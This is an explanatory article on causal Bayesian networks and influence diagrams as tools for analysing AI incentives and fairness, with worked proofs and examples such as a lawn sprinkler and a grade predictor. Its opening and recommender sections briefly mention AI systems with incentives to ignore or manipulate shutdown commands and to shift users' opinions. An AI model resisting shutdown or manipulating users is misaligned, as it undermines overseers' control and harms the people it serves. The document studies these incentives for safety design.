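# Bayesian networks and influence diagrams as models of AI systems, their safety and their fairness

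## Bayesian networks, causal models and influence diagrams

A Bayesian network is a graph that shows how uncertain facts depend on one another. Each node stands for a variable, such as whether it rained last night, and an arrow from one node to another shows that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first. An influence diagram adds nodes for the choices someone can make and for what that person wants to achieve. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people choose well under uncertainty. Since 2019, researchers at DeepMind, the University of Oxford and elsewhere have used them to work out what an AI system has reason to do if its training rewards it for maximising some objective.

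The worry behind this work is that an objective rarely captures everything a system's designers want. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), which collects much of the theory, takes as the worst case a system with an incentive to ignore or manipulate an instruction to shut down. In more ordinary cases, a program that predicts students' grades might treat applicants differently because of their gender, or a recommender system might shift its users' opinions so that they click more predictably. Each case involves a claim about what affects what, and stating that claim exactly requires a causal model, which builds on a model of probabilities.

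### Seeing and doing

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work underlies most of this theory, sorted questions about the world into three levels. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) calls them seeing, doing and imagining, and illustrates the last two with a driver. Whether the car will avoid an accident if the driver brakes hard is a question about doing, while whether the hard braking prevented the accident is a question about imagining, because it involves a drive that never took place. Questions at each level require a richer model than those at the level below.

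Carey works through the levels on a sprinkler and a lawn, a pair of variables that also serves Hammond, Everitt and colleagues (2023), in *Causality*, a plain-language introduction to the same models. Let S = 1 mean that the sprinkler is on and H = 1 that the grass is healthy, with these joint probabilities:

| Sprinkler | Grass | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| on (S = 1) | healthy (H = 1) | 0.45 |
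| on (S = 1) | unhealthy (H = 0) | 0.05 |
| off (S = 0) | healthy (H = 1) | 0.05 |
| off (S = 0) | unhealthy (H = 0) | 0.45 |

Someone who looks over the fence and sees healthy grass can raise their probability that the sprinkler is on from 0.5 to 0.9. The total probability of healthy grass is 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, where 0.45 is the probability that the grass is healthy and the sprinkler is on, so P(S=1 | H=1) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

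A Bayesian network for these variables has two nodes and one arrow, S → H. In general it consists of a directed graph without cycles (nobody who follows the arrows ever returns to the starting point) and, for each variable, a probability distribution given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The joint distribution is the product of these pieces:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ),

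where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. For the lawn this reads P(s, h) = P(s) P(h | s), and the first row of the table comes out as 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. With two variables the factorisation saves nothing. With twenty yes-or-no variables, a full table needs more than a million numbers, while a network in which no variable has more than two parents needs at most eighty. The saving comes from the missing arrows, each of which asserts that some variable tells one nothing further about another.

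The table does not settle which way the arrow should point. The graph H → S, with P(s, h) = P(h) P(s | h), reproduces the same four numbers, and as a Bayesian network it is just as good. The two graphs part company only when somebody acts. Suppose a gardener rolls out healthy turf. Pearl's notation for such an intervention is do(H=1), meaning that someone sets the variable H from outside and thereby cuts it off from its usual causes. New turf has no effect on the sprinkler, so

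P(S=1 | do(H=1)) = P(S=1) = 0.5,

against 0.9 for a person who merely sees healthy grass. Turning on the sprinkler does affect the lawn, and here acting and seeing agree: P(H=1 | do(S=1)) = P(H=1 | S=1) = 0.9. Anyone who had drawn the arrow the other way would have got both answers wrong, predicting that fresh turf makes a running sprinkler 90% likely and that switching on the sprinkler does nothing for the grass.

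A causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network whose arrows also give the correct distribution under every intervention. To calculate that distribution, we replace the factor of the variable being set with the chosen value and keep all the other factors in the factorisation. This assumes that the mechanisms are separate, so that changing one doesn't change the others.

Heckerman and Shachter object to that assumption in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), because one must already know about causes to recognise a clean intervention. In their example, somebody gives a man a large sum of stolen money and tells him that it is stolen. The two variables are whether he considers himself wealthy and whether he considers himself happy. If he does not care where his money comes from, the gift directly affects only the first. A more typical person would mind, so the gift would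 also affect his happiness directly. One therefore has to settle what the gift causes before using it to find out what wealth causes. Heckerman and Shachter prefer to start from decisions, and they count a decision as a cause of an outcome if the outcome could differ with a different choice. The circularity is probably less of a problem for software than for people, because an engineer can often overwrite one input to a program and leave the others unchanged.

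### Imagining: structural causal models

If we see that the grass is healthy, we can ask whether this same grass would be healthy with the sprinkler on. This counterfactual question differs from asking what happens to lawns in general when someone turns on a sprinkler, because the healthy grass is evidence about this particular lawn, and we have to keep that evidence when we imagine the sprinkler on. The usual notation is P(H_{S=1} = 1 | H = 1), where H_{S=1} is the state the grass would have under do(S=1).

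A causal Bayesian network is not enough to answer the question, because it gives only the probabilities relating sprinklers and lawns, not what makes one lawn respond differently from another. A structural causal model (SCM) represents these differences by putting all the randomness into separate noise variables. It has a set of endogenous variables, which are the variables of interest; a set of exogenous variables, one noise term for each endogenous variable, with a probability distribution under which they are independent; and, for each endogenous variable V, a function f_V that determines its value from its parents and its noise term. The values of the noise terms therefore determine the values of all the endogenous variables. An intervention replaces one of the functions with a constant.

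In Carey's first model of the lawn, a fair coin decides whether the sprinkler is on (S = 1). The grass is healthy (H = 1) according to the function H = S XOR E, where E is a noise term that equals 1 with probability 0.1, and XOR yields 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. So nine lawns in ten are healthy when the sprinkler is on and unhealthy when it is off, and the tenth is the reverse. Answering the counterfactual takes three steps.

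1. *Update the noise on the evidence.* Healthy grass arises in two ways: sprinkler on with E = 0 (probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45), or sprinkler off with E = 1 (probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). Given healthy grass, E is therefore 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1.
2. *Intervene.* Replace the function for the sprinkler with S = 1.
3. *Predict.* With S = 1 the grass is healthy exactly when E = 0, and the answer is 0.9.

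The second model keeps the coin, but the noise now determines which of three kinds of grass is present. The grass is always healthy with probability 0.1, healthy only if the sprinkler runs with probability 0.8, and never healthy with probability 0.1. (Carey prints 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, but those figures would make grass under a running sprinkler healthy 95% of the time, and the two models would then give different results for an intervention.) Observing healthy grass rules out the never-healthy kind. The always-healthy kind then has probability 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and the kind that depends on the sprinkler has probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Both are healthy under a running sprinkler, so the probability that the grass would have been healthy with the sprinkler on is 1.

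Yet the two models make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe or bring about. Both produce the original table, and in both the grass is healthy 90% of the time when someone switches the sprinkler on and 10% of the time when someone switches it off. Listing the four ways a lawn could respond to a sprinkler shows where the models differ. Heckerman and Shachter list the same four for a smoker who must decide whether to quit and who may or may not get cancer.

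| Kind of lawn | Sprinkler on | Sprinkler off | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the sprinkler | healthy | unhealthy | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Always healthy | healthy | healthy | 0 | 0.1 |
| Never healthy | unhealthy | unhealthy | 0 | 0.1 |
| Reverses the sprinkler | unhealthy | healthy | 0.1 | 0 |

Watering ruins one lawn in ten in the first model and none in the second. An experiment measures only the totals, which are the same in both models. The probability of healthy grass is 0.9 with the sprinkler on (0.9 + 0 in the first model, 0.8 + 0.1 in the second) and 0.1 with it off (0 + 0.1 and 0.1 + 0). If a is the share of lawns that are healthy with or without watering, the counterfactual probability is 0.9 + a. Any value of a from 0, as in the first model, to 0.1, as in the second, fits the same experiments, so they show only that the counterfactual probability is between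 0.9 and 1. A more exact answer requires an assumption about the functions that no trial on the lawn could check, which is one of the long-standing complaints about counterfactuals. Hammond and colleagues concede a related practical drawback, which is that SCMs require deterministic relationships, and these are often hard to establish.

### Reading independence off the graph

Even without any numbers, a graph can show that one variable carries no information about another. The test for this is called d-separation, and it covers every path between the two variables, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. Given a set Z of variables whose values are known, whether information can flow along a path depends on the pattern of arrows at each node it passes through.

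- **Chain**, A → B → C. Let a timer switch the sprinkler, which waters the grass. The timer setting is a clue to the state of the grass, until one knows whether the sprinkler ran; after that it adds nothing. A chain is open unless its middle node is in Z.
- **Fork**, A ← B → C. Let the sprinkler also wet the paving beside the lawn. Wet paving suggests healthy grass, because both have the same cause, but to someone who already knows that the sprinkler ran, the paving says nothing more. A fork, too, is open unless its middle node is in Z.
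- **Collider**, A → B ← C. Here the rule turns round: the path is closed unless the middle node, or something downstream of it, is in Z.

The collider behaves differently from the other structures, and the first lawn model contains an example. The grass H has two parents, the sprinkler S and the noise term E, which are independent because E equals 1 with probability 0.1 whether the sprinkler is on or off. But once someone sees that the grass is healthy, they know that E was 0 if the sprinkler was on and 1 if it was off. Observing the common effect has made the two independent causes completely dependent. Observing a variable further downstream can also make the causes dependent, though less strongly. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an example of Pearl's in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an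 alarm, and the alarm can lead the security company to telephone. A phone call alone makes the two causes dependent, since news of an earthquake then makes a burglary less likely.

Z d-separates two variables if it closes every path between them. Verma and Pearl proved in 1988 that d-separated variables are independent given Z in every model with that graph, whatever its probabilities. If some path stays open, at least one model with that graph makes the variables dependent, and Meek showed in 1995 that almost all do. One exception is the first lawn model with its noise replaced by a fair coin. The grass is then healthy half the time with or without water, although the arrow S → H is still there and the sprinkler still determines whether each individual lawn is healthy. A graph can thus prove that a dependence is absent, but can otherwise show only that one is possible. The graphical criteria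 for incentives, which are rules for answering questions about a decision problem from its graph alone, have the same limitation.

### Adding a decision-maker

The lawn example becomes a decision problem if someone controls the sprinkler. S becomes a decision node, usually drawn as a rectangle. H stays a chance node, and a new utility node U, usually drawn as a diamond or an octagon, holds the value of the outcome. Here U = H, so healthy grass is worth 1 and unhealthy grass 0. The resulting influence diagram, S → H → U, specifies a probability distribution for every node except S, because the decision-maker now chooses how S is set.

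A policy fills that blank with a rule that gives each decision, possibly with some randomness, as a function of what the decision-maker observes. Here the decision-maker observes nothing and chooses only the probability q of turning the sprinkler on. Expected utility is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q, which is highest at q = 1. An optimal policy maximises expected utility, and the only one here is to always turn the sprinkler on, which gives an expected utility of 0.9.

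Arrows into the decision node are called information links. An arrow into H means that H depends on its parent, while an arrow into S means only that the decision-maker knows the parent's value before choosing and may use it. Hammond and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who sees whether it is raining before he decides whether to turn on the sprinkler. It rains 30% of the time, and the grass turns green if it gets water from either source. He has four deterministic policies. If he waters only when it is dry, or waters regardless, the grass is certain to be green. If he waters only in the rain, or never, it is green with probability 0.3. The first two policies are both optimal, though only one of them uses the information about rain. Because such ties can occur, definitions in this field are often stated in terms of what holds under *every* optimal policy.

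An ordinary influence diagram has some causal content, because it has to predict the effects of each choice. But an arrow between two chance nodes that the decision does not affect need not be causal and may point either way, as in a plain Bayesian network. In a causal influence diagram (CID), every arrow into a node other than a decision stands for direct causation. Once a policy is in place, the diagram becomes a causal Bayesian network in which one can intervene on any variable.

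When a model includes a decision-maker, however, "intervene" becomes ambiguous. Suppose somebody plans to lay green turf on Mr Jones's lawn. If Mr Jones learns of it before he settles on a policy, he has no reason to water and may change his habits. If nobody tells him, he keeps watering in dry weather. Hammond and colleagues distinguish these as interventions before and after the choice of policy. The definitions here concern the second kind, in which the policy stays fixed.

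Counterfactuals require one more refinement, the structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim"). *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a CID together with a noise term for every node, a probability distribution under which those terms are independent, and a function for every node that is not a decision. A SCIM is therefore an SCM without functions for its decision nodes. A policy supplies the missing function for a decision, mapping the decision's parents and its noise term to an action. The noise term allows the policy to randomise. Adding a policy π to a SCIM M gives an ordinary SCM, written M_π, in which all the earlier rules for interventions and counterfactuals apply.

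In the lawn example, S is now a decision, and the optimal policy, "always water", supplies its missing function. Suppose the grass turns out healthy, and we want to know whether it would have been healthy without water. Under the first set of functions, where H = S XOR E, observing S = 1 and H = 1 means the noise was 0, so the grass would certainly have been unhealthy with the sprinkler off. Under the second set, the same evidence leaves a probability of 0.1 / 0.9, or one in nine, that the grass is of the always-healthy kind and would have been healthy anyway. A counterfactual about a system with a decision in it also depends on what the decision-maker does, not only on how the world works. If a coin had controlled the sprinkler, as it did before there was a decision-maker, and we knew only that the grass was healthy, the two probabilities would have been 0.1 and 0.2.

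Everitt and colleagues illustrate the SCIM with a recommender system. The decision D is whether to show political or apolitical posts. The posts affect the user's opinion O (D → O), and posts and opinion together affect the number of clicks U (D → U and O → U), which is the utility. The functions are O = f_O(D, noise) and U = f_U(D, O, noise). The model can be used to calculate how many clicks the system's chosen posts would get if the user held the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. The calculation holds the noise fixed, computes the opinion under apolitical posts, and uses that opinion in f_U with the posts the policy actually chose. This is a nested counterfactual, an intervention whose value is the outcome of another intervention. It isolates the part of the system's influence that occurs through the user's opinions, which is the part relevant to concerns about manipulation.

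### From decision analysis to AI

Influence diagrams are older than Pearl's causal models. They are usually traced to *Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis* (title as given in the bibliography of *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*), a report that Miller, Merkhofer, Howard, Matheson and Rice of SRI wrote for DARPA in 1976. Analysts at the time used decision trees, which grow very quickly because they branch at every choice and every chance event. Howard and Matheson (2005) later credited influence diagrams with replacing awkward manipulations of these trees with a single picture of the order of decisions and the information available at each. Their best-known account of the method, *Influence Diagrams*, dates from 1981, appeared in a 1984 collection and was reprinted in 2005. In it they call the encoding of probabilistic dependence one of the most perplexing parts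 of deciding under uncertainty. In 1986 Ross Shachter showed how to solve a diagram directly, by reversing arrows and removing nodes until only the best decision is left.

For years, decision analysts studied the effects of decisions but avoided the word "cause", largely because nobody had defined it precisely, as Heckerman and Shachter (1994) observed in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*. That paper already uses the term "causal influence diagram". In such a diagram, once the values of a node's parents are known, changing the decisions must make no further difference to the node. A bet on a fair coin shows why such a condition was needed. The chance of winning is one half whether the player calls heads or tails, so an ordinary influence diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to the result, even though the bet helps determine who wins. The 1994 condition requires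 the arrow. It is still weaker than the modern condition, because it constrains only how variables respond to decisions, not the causes of variables that no decision can affect. The choice between the two conditions affects which conclusions a diagram supports.

In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid combined influence diagrams with structural functions and called the result a functional influence diagram. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge it as the original version of the SCIM and say they changed the name only because "SCM" had become the more common term. The application to AI systems began with the 2019 paper by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, which used CIDs without structural functions. A preprint of January 2020, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, introduced the SCIM. It also criticised the earlier definition of an incentive for counting events that an agent could not feasibly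 bring about. *Agent Incentives* merged the two lines of work in 2021, and most later papers in the field start from its definitions.

The main change in 2019 was in how the diagrams were used. A decision analyst draws a diagram of a client's problem to recommend a choice. Everitt and colleagues instead assume that a well-trained system's choice is close to optimal for its objective, and use the diagram to predict what the system will respond to and what it will try to influence. Carey points out that the theory is not specific to machines but should fit them better than it fits people, because engineers train AI systems on explicit objective functions, while human motives only loosely take that form. Most of the early theorems are restricted to one decision, but this still covers supervised learning, where the decision is a prediction, and the choice of a whole policy in reinforcement learning,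 where a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

The main advantage of a graph, however, is that people can draw it without knowing much. Nobody at a company that runs a recommender could write down f_O, the function that turns posts into opinions, but its engineers know that posts can change opinions and that opinions affect clicks. They also know which data the system receives and what it is rewarded for, because they chose both. This is enough for some conclusions. Carey explains that when a sound rule excludes an incentive based on the graph, the incentive is absent from every decision problem with that graph, whatever f_O is. Different training methods can yield different graphs for the same task, so Everitt, Ortega and colleagues propose that designers compare methods by the incentives each graph allows. Game trees, the standard tool for modelling strategic behaviour, suit this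 purpose less well because different branches may contain different variables.

The designer does, however, have to be right about which arrows to leave out. Including an arrow from posts to opinions means assuming only that posts may have a direct effect on opinions, of any size, whereas omitting it means assuming that they have no direct effect for any user. Every proof that an incentive is absent relies on missing arrows of this kind, so it is only as good as the designer's reasons for omitting them.

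## Which facts an optimal decision depends on

The smallest diagram in which an observation may or may not matter has three arrows: W → D, W → U and D → U. The decision-maker sees W, chooses D, and receives a utility U that may depend on both. Let W be the result of a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and let D also be 0 or 1.

Whether the decision-maker needs to look at the coin depends on the utility function. If U = 2D + WD, then D = 0 yields 0 and D = 1 yields 2 or 3, so D = 1 is always best and yields 2.5 on average whether or not the decision-maker looks. If instead U = D(2W − 1), then D = 0 still yields 0, but D = 1 yields 1 when the coin lands 1 and −1 when it lands 0. A decision-maker who cannot see the coin then averages 0 whatever they choose, but one who can see it averages 0.5 by choosing D = 1 only when the coin lands 1.

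Both problems have the same graph, so we can tell from the graph alone only that the coin might matter. Without the arrow W → U, the coin could affect utility only through the decision, so looking at it would be pointless whatever the utility function or the coin's bias.

### What a graph can settle

Researchers in this field use graphical criteria, which depend only on the graph, to rule out incentives. Carey calls a criterion sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive for a graph, the incentive is absent from every model with that graph. A criterion is complete if it rules out the incentive whenever the graph alone is enough to do so. So if a complete criterion does not rule out an incentive, the incentive is present under some choice of functions and probabilities for that graph.

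Either property is easy to get without the other. A rule that excludes no observations is sound, because it never excludes a useful one, and a rule that excludes every observation is complete. A more sensible rule excludes all observations if no directed path leads from the decision to a utility node. This rule is sound, because such a decision cannot affect utility, but it is far from complete. It fails to exclude the coin in the coin graph without the arrow W → U, where the decision affects utility but the coin is still useless. A rule that is both sound and complete cannot be improved, because any rule that excluded more would exclude a useful observation in some model.

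As with d-separation, the graph can show that an incentive is absent but not that it is present. When a complete criterion does not exclude an incentive, the graph *admits* it, which means that at least one model with that graph has the incentive, though a particular model may lack it. For example, the coin graph admits a use for the coin, but the coin has no use in the model with U = 2D + WD. How often an admitted incentive is present and how strong it is depend on the numerical probabilities and utilities.

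The graph is more useful for ruling out an unwanted incentive than for confirming a desired one. It may prove that a program has no incentive to use an applicant's gender, but it can show only that a system might have an incentive to obey a command to stop.

### Material observations and the value of information

Write V*(M) for the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve in a model M. An observation W is material if deleting the information link W → D lowers this maximum:

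V*(M without W → D) < V*(M).

With U = D(2W − 1), the maximum falls from 0.5 to 0, so the coin W is material. With U = 2D + WD, the maximum stays at 2.5, so W is not material. Equivalently, W is material when every optimal policy uses it. If some optimal policy ignored W, it would still be available after the deletion, and the maximum could not fall.

Decision analysts cared about this because immaterial observations make problems needlessly hard to solve. A yes-or-no decision with three yes-or-no observations has eight possible situations and therefore 2⁸ = 256 deterministic policies. If one of the observations is immaterial, the 16 policies that ignore it include an optimal one. Nielsen and Jensen (1999), in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, wanted the same saving for computer programs, which otherwise build very large tables of what to do after every possible past.

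The value of information extends the idea to facts that the decision-maker does not yet see. It is the difference between the best expected utility with the fact and without it, so the coin's value is 0.5 in the second problem and 0 in the first. Everitt and colleagues need to know only whether this value is positive, so they add a link X → D to the diagram and check whether X is material in the new diagram. X must not be downstream of the decision, because the new link would then create a cycle, and the decision-maker would have to know the result of a choice before making it.

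The value of observing two variables together can differ from the sum of their separate values. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 1998) describes a contest in which someone flips two fair coins and awards a prize if they match. Seeing only one coin leaves the probability of a prize unchanged, but seeing both reveals whether there is a prize. If a contestant earns 1 for guessing correctly whether the coins match, observing either coin alone has a value of 0 and observing both has a value of 0.5. Carey's later versions of the definitions apply to sets of variables, so they can cover such cases.

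### The requisite-observation test

The graphical test for materiality is due to Fagiuoli and Zaffalon (1998) and to Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001). Let Pa^D be the parents of the decision, that is, everything the decision-maker observes, and let U^D be the utility nodes downstream of the decision. An observation W is nonrequisite if

W ⊥ U^D | {D} ∪ (Pa^D without W),

where ⊥ stands for d-separation. In words, the decision and the other observations close every path between W and the utilities that the decision can affect. If some path stays open, W is requisite.

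Utilities that the decision cannot affect are excluded because no information can help the decision-maker improve them. The decision is treated as known to block the path W → D → U, which exists only because the policy can use W. The other observations are also treated as known because they may make W redundant, just as having read a letter makes a summary of it redundant.

They may also make W useful. Let S be the answer to a question and K a key, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The decision-maker sees the key and a coded message C = K × S, chooses D, and receives U = S × D, so that D = S earns 1 and D = −S loses 1. The key alone is unrelated to the answer, and so is the message alone, but their product is K × K × S = S. A decision-maker who sees both can therefore earn 1 every time, while one who sees only the key or only the message averages 0. In the graph K → C ←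 S → U, the message is a collider, and observing it opens the path from the key to the utility. If the designers took the message away, the key would become nonrequisite. A test showing that an input is harmless therefore holds only for the current list of inputs, and the designers have to repeat it whenever that list changes.

The proof of soundness shows that a decision-maker can ignore all the nonrequisite observations (N) at once, and use only the requisite ones (R), without lowering its expected utility.

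1. *The nonrequisite observations are irrelevant as a group.* By definition, each member of N is d-separated from U^D given D and all the other observations, including the other members of N. The proof needs more than this, namely that D and R alone separate the whole of N from U^D. Suppose they did not. Then an open path would run from some member of N to a utility node. Take the last member of N on that path before it reaches the utility node. The remaining stretch contains no other member of N, so adding the rest of N to the known variables cannot close it. But then this last member is not d-separated from U^D given the decision and the other observations, which contradicts its being nonrequisite.
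2. *The best decision does not vary with N.* It follows that E[U | d, r, n] = E[U | d, r] for every decision d and all values r and n that can occur together, where U is the total of the utilities in U^D. Each option is worth the same whatever N turns out to be.
3. *Some optimal policy ignores N.* Start from any optimal policy. For each value r, choose a value of N that can occur together with it, and let the new policy do on seeing r what the old one did on seeing that pair. The old policy's choice was best for that pair, so by step 2 it is best for every pair that contains r.

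The new policy is optimal and uses only requisite observations. It is still available after somebody deletes the link from a nonrequisite W, so the deletion cannot lower the maximum, and W is immaterial whatever the functions and probabilities. (Everitt and colleagues choose a single value of N for all r in their version of step 3. That leaves a gap when the chosen value can never occur together with some r, and choosing one for each r closes it.)

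Step 1 needs an argument because the corresponding claim about probabilities is false. If two thermometers always agree, someone who can see one learns nothing from the other, but someone who throws both away no longer knows the temperature. The graphical test avoids this mistake by counting both thermometers as requisite, because each still has an open path to the utility through the temperature itself, which nobody observes directly.

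### Why dependence is not enough

Completeness is the converse claim that every requisite observation is material in at least one model with the graph. It does not follow from the theory of d-separation alone. That theory guarantees that an open path allows W and U to be dependent in some model, but a decision-maker may have no use for the dependence.

One reason is that W may change the spread of the outcomes without changing their average. Let U = D + WZ, where Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The outcome is a gamble when W = 1 and certain when W = 0, but the expected utility is D in both cases, and the optimal decision depends only on expected utility. The other reason is that W may change the options' average utilities without changing their order. If U = 2D + WD, changing W from 0 to 1 raises the value of the better option, D = 1, from 2 to 3, but it remains the better option.

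Nielsen and Jensen noticed that Shachter's method for problems with several decisions retained some variables that affect what a decision is worth but not which decision is best. They offered what they called a complete algorithm instead. Everitt and colleagues later found two faults in their argument. The first is in the criterion, which tests whether an observation W is connected to the utilities given *all* the observations, including W. Knowing W closes every path that starts from W, so on a literal reading the criterion would dismiss every observation, however useful. This may be only a slip of notation.

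The second, more serious fault is that Nielsen and Jensen inferred that a decision requires an observation because the probabilities of a relevant utility vary with that observation. In the model with U = 2D + WD, the utility is relevant to the decision and its probabilities vary with the coin, but the best choice does not. The result they wanted to prove is true, because another model with the same graph does make the coin material, but their argument does not produce such a model.

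Everitt and colleagues published a correct proof for problems with a single decision, first in a 2019 preprint. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, and separately Lee and Bareinboim, reached the same result in 2020. Everitt and colleagues' proof constructs a suitable model for any graph with a requisite observation. They obtain this model from a construction for a broader concept that also covers facts the decision-maker never sees.

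### Response incentives

A system can depend on facts that are not among its inputs. A program that sees only an applicant's income will change its decision if something else changes the income. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that a policy responds to a variable X if, for some intervention do(X = x) and some setting ε of the noise terms, the decision comes out differently from what it would otherwise have been:

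D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε).

The policy itself stays fixed under the intervention. X has a response incentive if *every* optimal policy responds to it.

A variable can have value of information without a response incentive. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, by Carey, Langlois and two co-authors, gives the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. The pilot would benefit greatly from knowing the altitude, but nothing the pilot does can depend on it.

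Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the graph's minimal reduction. The graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision D.

The 2020 preprint states the same criterion as three conditions. A directed path must lead from X to some observation W, another must lead from the decision to a utility node, and W must have an open path to that utility node given the decision and the other observations. In the preprint's example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and wants the students to do well in a test. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class, which affects attendance and so the results. This number can have a response incentive. The lecturer also knows the reviews of a recent paper, which are irrelevant to the test. Illness among the students is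 relevant, but the lecturer cannot learn of it in time.

To prove soundness, suppose that the minimal reduction contains no directed path from X to D. The previous proof gives an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. An intervention on X can change only variables downstream of X, and none of the observations this policy uses is downstream of X. The intervention therefore leaves the decision unchanged for every setting of the noise. Since this optimal policy does not respond to X, there is by definition no response incentive on X.

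To prove completeness, suppose the minimal reduction contains such a path, and that it enters the decision through a requisite observation W. Because W is requisite, an open path connects it to some utility node U downstream of the decision. That path may pass through colliders, each open because the decision-maker sees the collider or something downstream of it. The construction turns this path into a longer version of the coded message.

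- Place independent fair coins S₀, S₁, …, Sₘ, each worth +1 or −1, at the points where the arrows of the path diverge.
- Let each collider multiply the coins on either side of it, so that the decision-maker sees S₀S₁, S₁S₂, and so on up to Sₘ₋₁Sₘ.
- Let U = D × Sₘ, where D may be −1, 0 or 1.
- Let W = X × S₀, where X is ordinarily 1.

Other variables on the relevant paths copy the value before them, and everything else is 0. To earn the maximum of 1, the decision-maker multiplies W by all the products. Every coin except the last then appears twice and cancels, which leaves D = Sₘ.

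If X is set to 0, W also becomes 0, and the remaining products carry no information about Sₘ because they depend only on whether neighbouring coins agree. Under this intervention, any policy's decisions match Sₘ no better than chance, so D × Sₘ averages 0. Without the intervention, D × Sₘ averages 1 under an optimal policy. The intervention must therefore change an optimal policy's decision for some setting of the noise, so every optimal policy responds to X. The argument needs small adjustments in a few special cases where two of the labelled variables are the same node.

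If X is the observation W, the construction also proves that the requisite-observation test is complete. Every optimal policy in the constructed model depends on W, and removing the link lowers the maximum expected utility.

To prove the criterion complete, it is enough to show that each graph it admits has one model in which the observation matters, even if that model is strange. If the only open path in a graph zigzags through several colliders, the observation may matter only in models that resemble a code. If an arrow runs directly from the observation to the utility, the observation can matter in much more ordinary models. The criterion does not distinguish between these two graphs, but a designer deciding which admitted incentives to worry about probably should.

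### The grade predictor

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a hypothetical university that uses a program to predict the grades of applicants. The university wants accurate predictions but does not want the program to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the grade at university:

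race → high school → education → grade → accuracy.

The decision is the predicted grade, which has an arrow into the utility node, accuracy. The program receives the applicant's high school and gender. The example assumes that gender affects no other variable except, possibly, the prediction.

Gender is nonrequisite because its only path to accuracy runs through the prediction, which the test treats as known. High school is requisite because it is connected to accuracy through education and grade, neither of which the program observes. The minimal reduction therefore removes the link from gender and keeps the one from high school. Race still has a directed path to the prediction through high school, so the graph admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

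For example, suppose every variable is either 0 or 1. Race and gender are independent, and both values of each are equally likely. The type of high school equals race with probability 0.8, and education and grade both equal the type of high school. Accuracy is 1 if the prediction equals the grade and 0 otherwise.

The program can then reach an accuracy of 1 by predicting the grade that goes with the school. This is the only optimal policy, because any other prediction for any kind of applicant would lose accuracy. It ignores gender but responds to race, since some applicants would have attended the other type of school, and received the other prediction, had their race been different. As with the lawn, the probabilities do not determine how many. It could be that 60% of applicants attend whichever school type matches their race, while the other 40%, divided equally between the types, would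 attend the same type regardless of race. Or race might make a difference to everybody, with 80% attending the type that matches their race and 20% attending the opposite type. Both versions give a match of 0.8. The share of applicants whose prediction depends on race can be anything from 60% to 100%, and the response incentive is present throughout that range. Whether such a response is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. Counterfactual fairness, for example, forbids it.

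Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive by hiding each student's high school from the program. Race then has no path to the prediction. In the numerical model, this lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.5, because half of all students get each grade and gender does not help predict which grade a student gets.

With the school hidden, however, every policy has an accuracy of 0.5, so every policy is optimal, including one that predicts high grades for all the men and low grades for all the women. The absence of a response incentive means that using gender cannot make the program more accurate, but the program may still use it. A designer can prevent this by also deleting the link from gender. Because gender is nonrequisite, deleting the link does not lower the highest attainable accuracy in any model with this graph.

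The table compares the two designs. The value of information is how much the best attainable accuracy rises when the program receives the variable in addition to its other inputs.

| Variable | Value of information, school visible | Response incentive, school visible | Value of information, school hidden | Response incentive, school hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | yes | 0.3 | no |
| Gender | 0 | no | 0 | no |
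| High school | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 | no |
| Education | 0 | no | 0.5 | no |

When the program has data on the school, adding data on race would not improve its predictions, because the school already provides all the information about the grade that race could. Every optimal policy still responds to race, so a university would change nothing by only keeping race out of the data. When the school is hidden, the program no longer responds to race, but data on race would raise its accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 by letting it guess the school.

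Everitt and colleagues regard such a positive value as a warning, because a program can gain access to a sensitive attribute through an unexpected correlation. Suppose somebody adds the applicant's postcode, which indicates race correctly 90% of the time. Predicting from the postcode gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Because the postcode is a requisite observation and race affects it, there is again a response incentive on race.

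The row for education shows that the graph alone cannot always determine the value of information. With the school visible, the graph allows education to have a positive value, because two students from the same school may have learned different amounts. In this model, students from the same school have learned the same amount, so the value is 0.

The response incentive also depends on the direction of the arrows. An ordinary influence diagram could instead have the arrow run from high school to race, because the prediction affects neither. The test for materiality would give the same results, because its proof relies only on independence. But race would no longer have a directed path to the prediction, so the criterion for response incentives would wrongly rule out a response to race. Everitt and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that the weaker 1994 notion of a causal influence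 diagram is not enough for response incentives.

### Computing the test

The number of paths between two nodes can grow exponentially with the size of a graph, so checking them one at a time soon becomes impractical. Shachter's Bayes-ball algorithm finds all the requisite observations in a single search. The search follows an imaginary ball that starts at the utility nodes downstream of the decision and travels along the arrows in either direction. Where the ball goes next from each node depends on whether the node's value is known and on where the ball came from.

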